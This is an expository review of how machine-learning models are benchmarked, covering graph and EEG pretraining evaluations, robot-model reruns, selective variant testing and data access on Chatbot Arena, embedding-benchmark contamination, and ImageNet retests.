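A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as scientific papers joined by citations. A graph neural network builds a representation of each node from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. Researchers usually pretrained and tested a network on the same graph, so their results didn't show whether it would be useful on a new one. One obstacle to using a network on a new graph was that every dataset described its nodes differently. Several groups addressed this by using a language model to turn each node's text into a vector. But according to *GSTBench* (Song, Liu and colleagues,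 2025), these groups also used different architectures, pretext tasks, pretraining graphs and ways of adapting the network, so nobody could tell which choice had helped.

Song and colleagues varied the pretext task and held the rest of the procedure fixed. They pretrained every network on the same graph of about 100 million papers, with the same text vectors, and tested two standard architectures. GCN gives neighbours fixed weights, while GAT learns how much weight to give each one. Of the five pretext tasks, GraphMAE hides the features of some nodes and reconstructs them from their neighbours. VGAE and link prediction both predict which nodes are connected. DGI and GRACE are contrastive, so they train the network to tell matching pairs of representations from mismatched ones.

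They then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on eight other graphs, with five labelled nodes per category. Five of these graphs resemble the pretraining data, and the other three come from online shops.

| Mean accuracy, in % | Similar graphs, GCN | Similar graphs, GAT | Shop graphs, GCN | Shop graphs, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | 68.3 | 71.1 | 32.6 | 35.1 |
| GraphMAE | 71.4 | 72.8 | 36.3 | 36.5 |
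| VGAE | 68.4 | 71.9 | 36.8 | 40.9 |
| Link prediction | 68.7 | 70.8 | 33.7 | 35.8 |
| GRACE | 68.4 | 70.4 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| DGI | 67.3 | 71.3 | 32.1 | 34.9 |

GraphMAE was the most dependable method. It improved accuracy on seven of the eight graphs with both architectures and made little difference on the eighth. VGAE did best on the shop graphs, while the two contrastive methods barely improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. The untrained networks did surprisingly well because the text vectors already contained much of the information.

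GRACE lowers the GAT's accuracy by 0.7 points, to 70.4%. Comparing results across architectures would hide this drop, because GRACE with a GAT still beats an untrained GCN (68.3%) by 2.1 points.

GraphMAE's advantage disappeared when Song and colleagues fine-tuned the whole GCN for node classification on the five similar graphs, and pretraining on 100 million nodes brought no measurable benefit. The network reached 72.2% from random weights, while the pretrained versions reached 71.8% to 72.0%. The network without pretraining beat the frozen GraphMAE version (71.4%), though fine-tuning also included a search for the best learning rate.

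Pretraining did help with predicting missing links, even with fine-tuning. On the similar graphs, GraphMAE raised the GCN's score from 0.720 to 0.749, where 1 means the true link always ranks first. VGAE lowered it to 0.691. Most of GraphMAE's gain came from two small citation graphs, and no method made much difference on the shop graphs.

Song and colleagues took method-specific settings, such as the share of edges that GRACE removes, from the original papers. Those settings were chosen for training on a single graph, so using them here may have put the contrastive methods at a disadvantage. Song and colleagues also picked each method's best checkpoint (a saved version of the network) by its average performance on the downstream datasets, which slightly favours all the pretrained networks over the untrained one.

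### EEG: different data, heads and test subjects

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Developers pretrain EEG models mostly by hiding parts of a recording and having the model fill them in. Downstream tasks include detecting seizures, identifying sleep stages and telling which movement a person is imagining. *EEG-FM-Compass* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 55 such models, two thirds of them from 2025 or 2026.

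The original papers tested these models in very different ways. *EEG-FM-Bench* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives four examples. The EEGPT paper froze the model and trained a linear classifier, the REVE paper fine-tuned its model in two stages, and the CBraMod and CSBrain papers used heads designed for particular datasets. The papers also used largely different tasks, according to *NeuroAtlas* (2026), apart from two popular collections of hospital recordings, TUAB and TUEV. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) examined the papers on five models and found that none had run the other four models under its own protocol.

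Papers also differ in whether they test a model on people it wasn't trained on. Most do, but in emotion recognition, researchers commonly train and test on the same people.

Researchers cut each EEG recording into segments of a few seconds, so one person may supply hundreds of examples. EEG signals vary from person to person, partly because skulls and electrode positions differ. If segments from one person end up in both the training and test data, a model can score well by recognising the person.

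A hypothetical EEG dataset contains 60 segments from each of 100 people, half of whom have epilepsy. A model has learned to tell whose EEG a segment is but nothing about epilepsy. If the researchers assign segments to training and testing at random, the model scores close to 100%, because the training data includes every person's diagnosis. On people who weren't in the training data, it scores about 50%, the level of chance. Splitting the data by person, so that nobody's segments appear in both training and testing, removes this shortcut.

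Training and testing on the same person is reasonable if people will use the system that way. For example, someone with a brain-controlled device might record a short calibration session first. Liu and colleagues therefore ran two evaluations, one on new people and one where the model first learned from a small part of the test person's data. They left the TUAB dataset out of the second because each person in it has only one label, normal or abnormal.

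Data can also leak between training and validation. *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for clinical EEG. According to Lahiri, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, it holds out whole people for testing but divides everyone else's segments at random between training and validation, so the same person can appear in both. Lahiri and colleagues write that this inflates EEG-Bench's results, but they didn't measure the effect separately. The validation scores are certainly too high, but the test scores could be higher or lower. Training on more people could raise them, while researchers may lower them by keeping a checkpoint that is merely good at recognising those people.

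Even a correct split can leave very few people to test on. One Alzheimer's dataset in Jeon and colleagues' study has 159 test segments from only four people, so the sample is much smaller than the number of segments suggests.

### Pretrained EEG models against simple baselines

Liu and colleagues compared 12 pretrained models with specialist methods, mostly small neural networks trained from scratch on the labelled data. They tuned each model's settings separately. The table shows results for seven of their 13 datasets, with every model tested on new people. Balanced accuracy is the average of each category's accuracy.

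| Balanced accuracy, in % | Best specialist | Best general-purpose pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement, BNCI2014001 | 46.8 | 53.0 (CBraMod) |
| Imagined movement, BNCI2014004 | 76.4 | 77.7 (Neuro-GPT) |
| Imagined movement, BNCI2015001 | 63.9 | 64.1 (LaBraM) |
| Response to a target, BNCI2014009 | 78.5 | 77.3 (CBraMod) |
| Response to a target, BNCI2014008 | 72.3 | 69.9 (CBraMod) |
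| Seizures, CHB-MIT | 80.2 | 78.1 (LUNA) |
| Abnormal recordings, TUAB | 81.5 | 81.9 (LUNA) |

The pretrained models do best on four of the seven, but only the first lead is large. LUNA's pretraining data included TUAB's recordings, though not their labels. The best model pretrained without those recordings scored 80.5%, less than the best specialist. LUNA also reached only 28.9% on the first dataset, where guessing would give 25%.

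Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) reported more favourable results in *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale*. They tested 30 pretrained models and 25 supervised baselines on 57 tasks, and the pretrained models did better on most. They also compared pretrained and from-scratch versions of ten architectures, and the pretrained version of each did better on average. The mean gain from pretraining was 8.2 points with all the labelled data but only 0.4 points with 2% of it, although developers most hope that pretraining will help when labels are scarce.

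However, only one of Chen and colleagues' 25 baselines is a traditional method, and Jeon and colleagues found a traditional method hard to beat. They trained a logistic regression on the strength of the signal in five frequency bands at each electrode. On emotion recognition and imagined movement, this baseline beat every frozen pretrained model they tested. On sleep staging, most of the frozen models beat it, but three of the six did no better than the same architecture with random weights.

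Fine-tuning improved the pretrained models, and the best of them beat the frequency-band baseline on three of five datasets. Jeon and colleagues also compared six pretrained models with untrained copies on those datasets, fine-tuning both. Pretraining raised the average score in 23 of 30 cases, but the gain exceeded twice the standard deviation between runs in only five. These results agree with Chen and colleagues about the direction of the effect, but suggest that a study of one model on one dataset can easily get that direction wrong.

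A programming error in Jeon and colleagues' own model suggests that frozen evaluation can mislead. The error made the model's filters remove almost everything above 1 Hz, including the brain rhythms that change when people imagine moving. The frozen model still ranked first among the six models on all the tasks that involved imagined movement or responses to events. After fine-tuning on one of those tasks, it scored 0.515, where guessing would score 0.5, while CBraMod scored 0.848.

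### Do a dozen benchmarks recreate the fragmentation?

Chen and colleagues list eleven other benchmarks for pretrained EEG models, each covering 3 to 17 models and 5 to 94 datasets. Protocols differ too. For example, Liu and colleagues report each model's result at the end of training, whereas Chen and colleagues use the checkpoint that did best on validation data. According to *EEG-FM-Audit* (2026), existing benchmarks explain their tuning poorly or leave it out.

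The same models can therefore rank differently from one benchmark to another. Lahiri and colleagues, who developed the model PRISM, compared results from EEG-Bench and EEG-FM-Bench on BCI-IV-2a, a dataset of four imagined movements.

| Accuracy, in % | EEG-Bench | EEG-FM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 28 | 38 |
| CBraMod | 31 | 35 |
| REVE | 41 | 33 |
| PRISM | 44 | 51 |

The first three models appear in reverse order. Lahiri and colleagues trace the disagreement to differences in validation splits, checkpoints, segment length (three seconds versus four), signal scaling and heads, and to developers' self-reported numbers. Using the same validation split and segment length removed the discrepancy for CBraMod but not for other models. Changing only the head raised PRISM's accuracy on this dataset from 38.9% to 54.3%.

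Other studies disagree even about whether CBraMod is better than EEGNet, a small network from 2018. These studies also use the same dataset, which Liu and colleagues call BNCI2014001.

| Accuracy, in % | CBraMod, fine-tuned | EEGNet, trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 53.0 | 45.0 |
| Jeon and colleagues | 35.1 | 48.2 |

CBraMod leads by 8 points in one study and trails by 13 in the other. Liu and colleagues tuned each model separately and tested on every person in turn, while Jeon and colleagues used one training schedule for all the pretrained models and tested on two people. Jeon and colleagues also used five-second segments, although CBraMod's pretraining used 30-second ones. Jeon and colleagues sensibly describe their scores as a lower bound on what each model can do.

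Benchmarks also disagree about whether larger models perform better. *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026) reports that they tend to rank higher, but neither Liu and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues found a consistent advantage. All three compared finished models that differ in many ways besides size, so none of these results is strong evidence about the effect of size. Chen and colleagues' experiment on pretraining data provides stronger evidence because they changed only the amount of data. Increasing it from 600 to 30,000 hours raised REVE's average score after fine-tuning by 4.2 points on new people and 6.7 points on people who were also in the training data.

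Rival benchmarks recreate some of the fragmentation. If one developer reports results on EEG-Bench and another on EEG-FM-Bench, readers again can't compare the two models directly. Developers can also pick the benchmark on which their model looks best. This is still an improvement, because each benchmark tests several models under one protocol, and a finding that recurs across benchmarks is more convincing than one from a single table. For instance, Liu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both found that frozen EEG models usually do much worse than fine-tuned ones. The rankings are less consistent, so someone choosing a model for a particular device will learn most from the benchmark whose test conditions are closest to their own.

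### Robots: most models take only one test

Vision-language-action models receive camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output a robot's movements. They usually build on models pretrained on images and text. They then learn from recorded demonstrations, with the demonstrator's movements as labels, so they aren't purely self-supervised.

Few robot models have been evaluated on the same benchmarks. The *vla-eval* team collected published results for more than 509 models on 17 benchmarks, mostly in simulation. Of these models, 81% had results on only one benchmark and 6% on three or more. The 657 results cover about 8% of the possible model-benchmark pairs, compared with 17.9% for language models before HELM.

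One reason is the work of connecting models to benchmarks. Each benchmark has its own simulator and needs particular software versions, which often conflict with those needed by the next benchmark or by the model. Connecting six models to 14 benchmarks one pair at a time would take 84 integrations. The team's toolkit runs each benchmark in its own isolated software environment and gives all models the same interface, so each model and each benchmark needs connecting only once, which takes 20 integrations.

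When the team reran published models, they found that papers often left out settings that the models depended on.

| Model and test | Setting | Success when right, in % | Success when wrong, in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA on LIBERO | where the robot's own position data come from | 97.8 | 42 |
| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long | how the software writes rotations | 95 | 56 |
| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal | how the software writes rotations | 97 | 83 |
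| GR00T on SimplerEnv | whether the simulator supplies the gripper's position | 30 to 55 | 0 |

The rotation error is easy to make because turning an object 270 degrees about an axis has the same result as turning it 90 degrees the other way. OpenVLA-OFT had learned from data that described rotations by one convention, but the team's first version of the software used another.

One option for these settings is wrong for the model, whereas several prediction heads or learning rates may be reasonable. The main danger is therefore that researchers who test a rival's model will choose the wrong option by mistake, get a poor score, and report a large but false improvement over it.

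With the settings corrected, most of the reruns on LIBERO came within a point of the published scores, but the order of two leading models changed. X-VLA's published success rate is 98.1% and π0.5's is 96.9%, whereas in the reruns π0.5 scored 97.7% and X-VLA 97.4%. With 2,000 attempts, each rerun has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so the reruns don't show which model is better.

### Leaderboards compiled from papers

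The *vla-eval* team also turned the 657 published results into a public leaderboard. An AI agent searched 1,704 papers for scores, and a person then reviewed every entry. The team had to decide which scores were comparable, because papers use the same benchmark in different ways. On the CALVIN benchmark, some papers train a model in three simulated environments and test it in a fourth, while others train it in all four, including the test environment. On LIBERO, some papers average over four groups of tasks and others over five.

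Sorting the scores by such rules prevents some bad comparisons. But it can't account for settings that a paper doesn't mention, and the reruns showed how much these settings can matter.

Researchers have been automating this kind of collection since 2019. Timmer, Wan and Hou (2025) reviewed the field in *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards*. They found that most programs look for a task, dataset, metric and score, and often keep only the best score in each paper, which favours papers that try many versions of a method.

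Research on these programs has the same problem as the tables they produce. According to Timmer and colleagues, different groups test their programs on different collections of papers and calculate success in different ways. When Timmer and colleagues recalculated one program's recall, the share of true results it found, they got 47.5% by averaging over papers and 34.9% by pooling all the results, which gives more weight to papers with many results.

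Timmer, Bölücü and Wan (2026) went through 43 papers by hand for *METALEAD* to find out what a table of best scores leaves out. An earlier dataset had recorded 295 results from these papers. *METALEAD* records 3,568, including 1,919 baselines (results for other methods, used for comparison). It also lists each model's training and test datasets separately, because a model usually does better on data like its training data.

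The baselines are especially valuable because they usually come closest to sharing a protocol with the new method. In the invented example of Heron and Wren, a table of best scores would show only the misleading seven-point gap. A table of all results would also include the Wren team's score for Heron, which shows a three-point gap on the same split and head. It still wouldn't show the unequal tuning, because METALEAD has no field for it.

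## Unequal preparation for a shared leaderboard: Chatbot Arena and text embeddings

Even when one organisation tests every model the same way, developers may have prepared very differently. One may submit a single model, while another tries dozens of versions on the leaderboard and publishes only the best score, or trains on data that closely resembles the test data. Researchers have documented such differences on two widely used leaderboards: Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on chatbots' answers, and MTEB, which tests models that turn text into vectors.

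### How votes become a ranking

Chatbot Arena opened in 2023. A user types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The site's founders described the method in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), when they had 100,000 votes to release. According to LMArena, which runs the site, users had cast more than three million votes by the site's second anniversary. Users write new prompts every day, so developers can't simply train their models to memorise a fixed list of questions.

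Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and predicts that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable, which *VisionArena* (2024) sets out as a logistic regression. The leaderboard then converts the strengths to a scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and a 10-point lead about 51%. Two models that were never paired can still be compared through shared opponents. This works if the battles are a fair sample, the kinds of prompts stay much the same, and chains of opponents link all the models.

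### Picking the best of many variants

In early 2025, Meta had 27 unnamed variants on the main leaderboard before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) identified these variants in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by sampling battles from the site, and found one private variant from the start-up Reka and none from academic labs. LMArena published scores only for models that became publicly available, so a provider could test many variants, release the best and leave the other scores unpublished. The paper discloses that Singh, Nan and several of their colleagues work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

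Picking the best of several equal variants raises the expected score through luck alone. Suppose a developer submits two identical models with a true score of 1,200, and chance makes each measured score either 1,190 or 1,210 with equal probability. The better score is 1,190 only if both come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The expected published score is therefore

¼ · 1,190 + ¾ · 1,210 = 1,205

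That is five points too high, and with three copies the excess grows to 7.5 points.

Real scores vary more smoothly. For a model that wins about half its battles, the standard error after n votes is roughly 347/√n points, if one ignores ties and treats the opponents' scores as known. The table shows this standard error multiplied by the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution.

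| Equal variants tested | Expected gain, 1,000 votes each | Expected gain, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, by the leaderboard's operator LMArena, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to this rough estimate. Singh and colleagues reported a much larger effect from a simulation, but their paper gives two inconsistent figures: about 100 points from ten variants in a summary, and about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. LMArena objected that the original plot drew scores from normal distributions whose arbitrary spread determined the result. The simulated figures are therefore poor evidence about the size of the effect.

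LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants. Suppose the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The best measured score will be about 32 points above the group's average, 29 from real differences and 3 from luck. LMArena argues that helping providers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job, and that new votes after release remove the luck.

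That is a good answer to the complaint about luck, but the 29 points still matter for fairness. A rival with ten variants just as good but no private tests would have to choose by other means and might release an average one. In the formula S(φ, D, p, h, b, m), the two developers have different tuning budgets b, and one has used part of its budget on the test itself. The chosen variant is also the one that Arena's users like best, and they may want different things from other users.

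Singh and colleagues tried private testing themselves. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so LMArena is right that the gap is within the expected noise. But a developer who publishes the higher score benefits from that noise. Two different variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. That gap is more likely to be partly real, although the margins of error still overlap.

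### Access to prompts and votes

Providers can also learn from the leaderboard's data. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt users send to that model. If another company hosts the model, its developer may have to rely on public data or request 20% of the conversations. Testing more variants brings in more data. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

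Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI had 20.4% and Google 19.2%. All proprietary models together had 61.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models had 8.9%. LMArena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% and that the paper had left out models such as Llama. The paper's two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, so the figures nearly agree once both sides define "open" the same way. LMArena said it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience.

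Old prompts are useful preparation because users repeat them. In Cohere's traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model three times, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena battles. They tested the three versions on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge.

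| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, in % | MMLU accuracy, in % |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, while accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has fixed prompts and no human votes, so nothing certain about Chatbot Arena follows from the result. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between the two rankings, but a correlation across ordinary models doesn't guarantee that a model trained for one test will gain as much on the other. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-style prompts, but weaker evidence of how many places a model would climb.

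It is also weak evidence that the gains are useless elsewhere. MMLU tests knowledge in a very different format, so a model could become better at conversation without scoring higher on the benchmark. Conversations from another service, rated by people who don't use Arena, would have been a more informative comparison.

### Retired models and changing prompts

Models that stop appearing in battles can also distort the scores. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the site's code listed only 47 as retired. This group included 88% to 89% of open models and 80% of proprietary ones.

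If users' prompts change after a model is retired, its old results no longer describe how it would perform. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D in 90% of battles on one task but only 20% on another. When D is retired before the second task becomes common, B's early wins still count and it ranks too high. On Chatbot Arena, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. The simulation shows how the error could arise but not how large it was on the real leaderboard.

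### What Arena changed

LMArena, now called Arena, has changed several rules since the paper appeared. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2025 it strengthened its filter for repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of votes, and improved how it gives less weight to battles between models that appear often. In September 2025 it began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. This directly addresses the luck in the worked example, if the final score is based mainly on the new votes.

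The table compares the paper's recommendations with the rules of April 2026, as given in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Providers receive private results and can withdraw a variant during testing |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at once | No fixed limit, subject to the system's capacity |
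| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such quota |
| Choose battles that reduce uncertainty fastest | Mostly equal sampling, with more battles for new and leading models |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

Arena prevents providers from stopping a test of a public model once it has begun. It also still gives developers of unreleased models the data from conversations with those models, to help improve them. Reweighting battles corrects the scores for unequal sampling but doesn't change who receives the data.

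The two sides still disagree about whether private testing was equally open to all providers. LMArena says that any provider could ask and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. It also points to a policy that LMSYS (2024), which then ran the site, published in March 2024. Singh and colleagues call the practice of testing many variants an "unstated policy" that only some providers knew about. LMArena promised in its reply to say explicitly that providers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier policy was unclear on this point. Neither side has published a full list of who asked for tests and who received them.

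### Text embeddings and MTEB

Developers of embedding models can prepare for public datasets in more conventional ways. An embedding model gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. Developers usually build one by further training a pretrained language model on pairs of texts, such as questions and matching answers. A search engine can use the model to convert a query and documents into vectors, then return the documents whose vectors are closest to the query's.

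*MTEB* (2022) introduced the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which covers eight kinds of task and 112 languages. The tasks include retrieval (search), grouping texts by topic, judging how similar two sentences are, and classifying texts with a linear classifier trained on the frozen vectors. In almost 5,000 experiments on more than 30 models, no model was best at every task. A large collaboration later produced *MMTEB* (2025), which has more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages.

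Many of these datasets come with a public training set. A developer who trains on it hasn't necessarily seen any test items, so this isn't contamination in the strict sense. But the model has practised on the same kind of text, labelled in the same way, and its score says less about how it will handle unfamiliar data. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how the benchmark's maintainers tried to make this visible. They ask developers to disclose their training data and calculate a zero-shot score:

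z = 1 − (benchmark datasets the model trained on) / (all benchmark datasets)

A model trained on 10 of 40 datasets would have a zero-shot score of 75%. At first, the maintainers showed only models with a score of 100% or with unknown training data. Users complained that this punished honesty, because disclosing a single dataset removed a developer's model from the leaderboard, while models whose developers disclosed nothing stayed on it. The maintainers dropped the filter and now just show the score.

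On the older English version of MTEB, the highest-ranked models had been trained on some of the benchmark's tasks. The zero-shot score can't show how much this helped them, since it counts a tiny dataset the same as a huge one. It also misses training on a close copy of a benchmark dataset under another name. To compare training methods, researchers can restrict the comparison further. *Causal2Vec* (2025), for example, compares only models trained on public retrieval datasets, which excludes models such as Qwen3 Embedding that were trained on non-public data.

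### Checking results and choosing prompts

MTEB's leaderboard originally used scores that developers reported on their own model pages. The maintainers replaced these with a central collection of results, where each submission needs working code for the model and a record of the versions used. Others can question a result before it is added. Outside contributors still run many of the tests, so the process is closer to peer review than to a rerun by the organisers.

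The change showed how much a score depends on how a model is run. Some models need "query:" before a search query and "passage:" before a document, and others need different instructions for each task. The BGE models scored far below their reported results until the maintainers added support for such prefixes. As with the robot models in *vla-eval*, an organiser who reruns a model with the wrong settings can give it an unfairly low score.

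Developers who choose their own instructions can select the ones that score best. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six models on 11 MTEB datasets with about 40 reasonable prompts per dataset. When bge-large used its best prompt for each dataset and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. Any of the six could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst, but no single contributor could arrange that on the public leaderboard.

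For most of the models, the reported scores were above the median for the prompts in the study. Developers needn't have intended this, since keeping whichever prompt worked best during development has the same effect. On several datasets, however, the BGE models' reported scores were lower than most prompts would have given. Enevoldsen, who helps to maintain MTEB, and Kostiuk recommend testing several prompts per task and publishing the spread. That would treat developers more equally, but it multiplies the computation required.

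Changes to the benchmark can make old and new scores incomparable. The maintainers correct mislabelled and duplicate examples, and they give each dataset, task and software release its own version number so that nobody mixes results by accident. They also keep the random starting points for clustering and classification fixed. Developers still criticised them for releasing changes that broke existing code in minor software updates, where users don't expect them. The maintainers admitted the problem, which arose mostly during the multilingual expansion, and said they now take more care to keep new versions compatible with old ones.

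### Private datasets

In October 2025, MTEB's maintainers and their collaborators launched RTEB, a retrieval benchmark with 20 open and 13 private datasets. The maintainers run the private tests themselves and promise not to publish models trained on that data. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) reports a "notable drop" for some models on the private datasets but gives no figures. Octen, a company whose model then ranked first overall, published the leaderboard's average scores for several models. A model scores higher when it places relevant documents near the top of its first ten results.

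| Average score on RTEB, in % | Open datasets | Private datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Octen-Embedding-8B | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| voyage-3-large | 74.3 | 82.8 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 72.2 | 80.8 |

Octen's model leads voyage-3-large by 5.2 points on the open datasets but trails it by 1.2 on the private ones. One would expect this if Octen had tuned its model more closely to the open datasets. But the private datasets also cover different subjects and languages, which may suit the other models better. All three models score higher on the private datasets, so a model can be overfitted to the open datasets and still score higher on the private ones.

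Developers may also have trained on the public sources of some private data. According to the launch post, one private dataset comes from TAT-QA, a public collection of questions about financial reports, and another from CoNaLa, a public programming challenge. Readers have to trust the people who hold the data, too. One of the launch post's authors lists Voyage AI, the company behind voyage-3-large, among his organisations on Hugging Face. Nothing suggests that the company used the private datasets, but such ties are a reason for benchmark organisers to publish who has access to the data.

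The maintainers have since stopped showing the private average. The page for MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* describes this as temporary. After a change to its code, MTEB ranks models on the open datasets alone, so for now a model's RTEB rank no longer reflects its performance on the private ones.

*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of large language models for German public administration, shows more clearly how much private datasets can change a ranking. The rank correlation between its ranking on public datasets alone and its full ranking, which adds private ones, is 0.91 for summarisation and 0.88 for question answering. Even so, about 41% of the models in question answering move by five or more places, and the changes are larger near the top. Because the full ranking includes the public datasets, a ranking on private data alone would probably agree less with the public one. Differences in subject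 matter may account for some of the movement, as they may in RTEB.

### What each remedy prevents

The two leaderboards have tried or considered four main remedies, and each deals with a different kind of unequal preparation.

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main gap | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test set | Developers can't train on the exact items | Similar public data may exist | Trusted people must run every test |
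| Submission limit | Less selection by trial and error | Developers can still select on other data | Less feedback for developers |
| Disclosure of training data | Readers can compare similar models | Developers may leave things out | Loss of trade secrets |
| Rerun by the organisers | Catches wrong or selectively reported scores | Unequal training remains | Computing time and staff |

Hidden test sets work best when the organisers can run the model on their own computers, as they did in SUPERB's 2022 challenge. If a company offers its model only through an online service, the organisers have to send the company the test questions, which it can then store, though it still lacks the correct answers. Chatbot Arena avoids this problem by continually collecting new prompts, but repeated prompts weaken that protection.

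A limit on submissions is easy to impose. GLUE allowed two a day and kept its test labels private. On Chatbot Arena, with 3,000 votes per variant, cutting the number of equally strong variants from 27 to three would reduce the expected gain from luck from about 13 points to 5. Retesting the chosen variant with new votes removes that gain, so a limit is more useful for giving competitors equal chances to select and equal access to data. Developers could try to evade the limit by submitting through several accounts.

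Disclosing data takes hardly any computation, and it helps most when readers use the disclosures to choose comparable models. MTEB's first filter shows that penalising disclosure encourages entrants to withhold information. Organisers could require every entrant to disclose its data, but companies unwilling to do so may stay away, and the leaderboard would then lose models that readers want to compare.

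For a large benchmark, reruns take more resources than any other remedy. According to *Causal2Vec*, testing one model with seven billion parameters on MTEB's English datasets takes more than 200 GPU-hours, so checking 100 such models would take over 20,000. In *Evaluating static models on RTEB*, stephantul, a developer of small embedding models, welcomes organiser-run tests because they stop people with a lot of computing power from climbing the leaderboard by trial and error, but notes that keeping the results up to date takes substantial effort. Organisers can reduce the work by rerunning only the leading models and a random sample of the rest, since a false score matters most near the top and the chance of a check discourages false reports elsewhere.

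## Do shared tests give lasting rankings and faster progress?

Each of these remedies burdens organisers or developers. Whether a leaderboard is worth that burden depends on two claims that people often conflate, that its ranking will hold on data that played no part in building the models and that a shared test makes a field advance faster. The evidence for the first claim is much better because researchers can check it by collecting new data, but they can't check the second by rerunning a field's history without its benchmarks.

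### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

By 2019, researchers had been comparing image classifiers on the same test pictures for about a decade. They often tuned their models directly on those pictures, so the best scores might have reflected years of adaptation to that particular set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten categories. They collected 10,000 new photographs from the website Flickr for ImageNet and 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 from the larger collection it was drawn from. They repeated the original labelling procedures as closely as they could, then tested models from the previous decade on both the old and the new pictures.

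The change in a model's error can be split into three parts. L_S is the error on the old test set and L_S′ is the error on the new one. L_D and L_D′ are the true error rates on the sources from which the old and new test sets were drawn.

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The first bracket measures adaptation to the old test pictures, the second measures how much the two sources differ, and the third measures random variation from drawing the new sample. With 10,000 pictures, that variation would rarely change a score by more than a point.

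| | Old accuracy, % | New accuracy, % | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet: NASNet Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10: PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10: Wide ResNet | 95.9 | 89.7 | 16 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10: random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |

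Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the models' ranking hardly changed. The two models that swapped places near the top of the ImageNet ranking had the same new accuracy to one decimal place.

Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set came with 1.1 extra points on the new set for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, so more accurate models lost less on the new pictures. If adaptation to the old pictures had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, since their developers could build on the most earlier results. The results are therefore good evidence that adaptation did not grow over the years. As Recht and colleagues note, they can't rule out adaptation that inflated every model's score by about the same amount.

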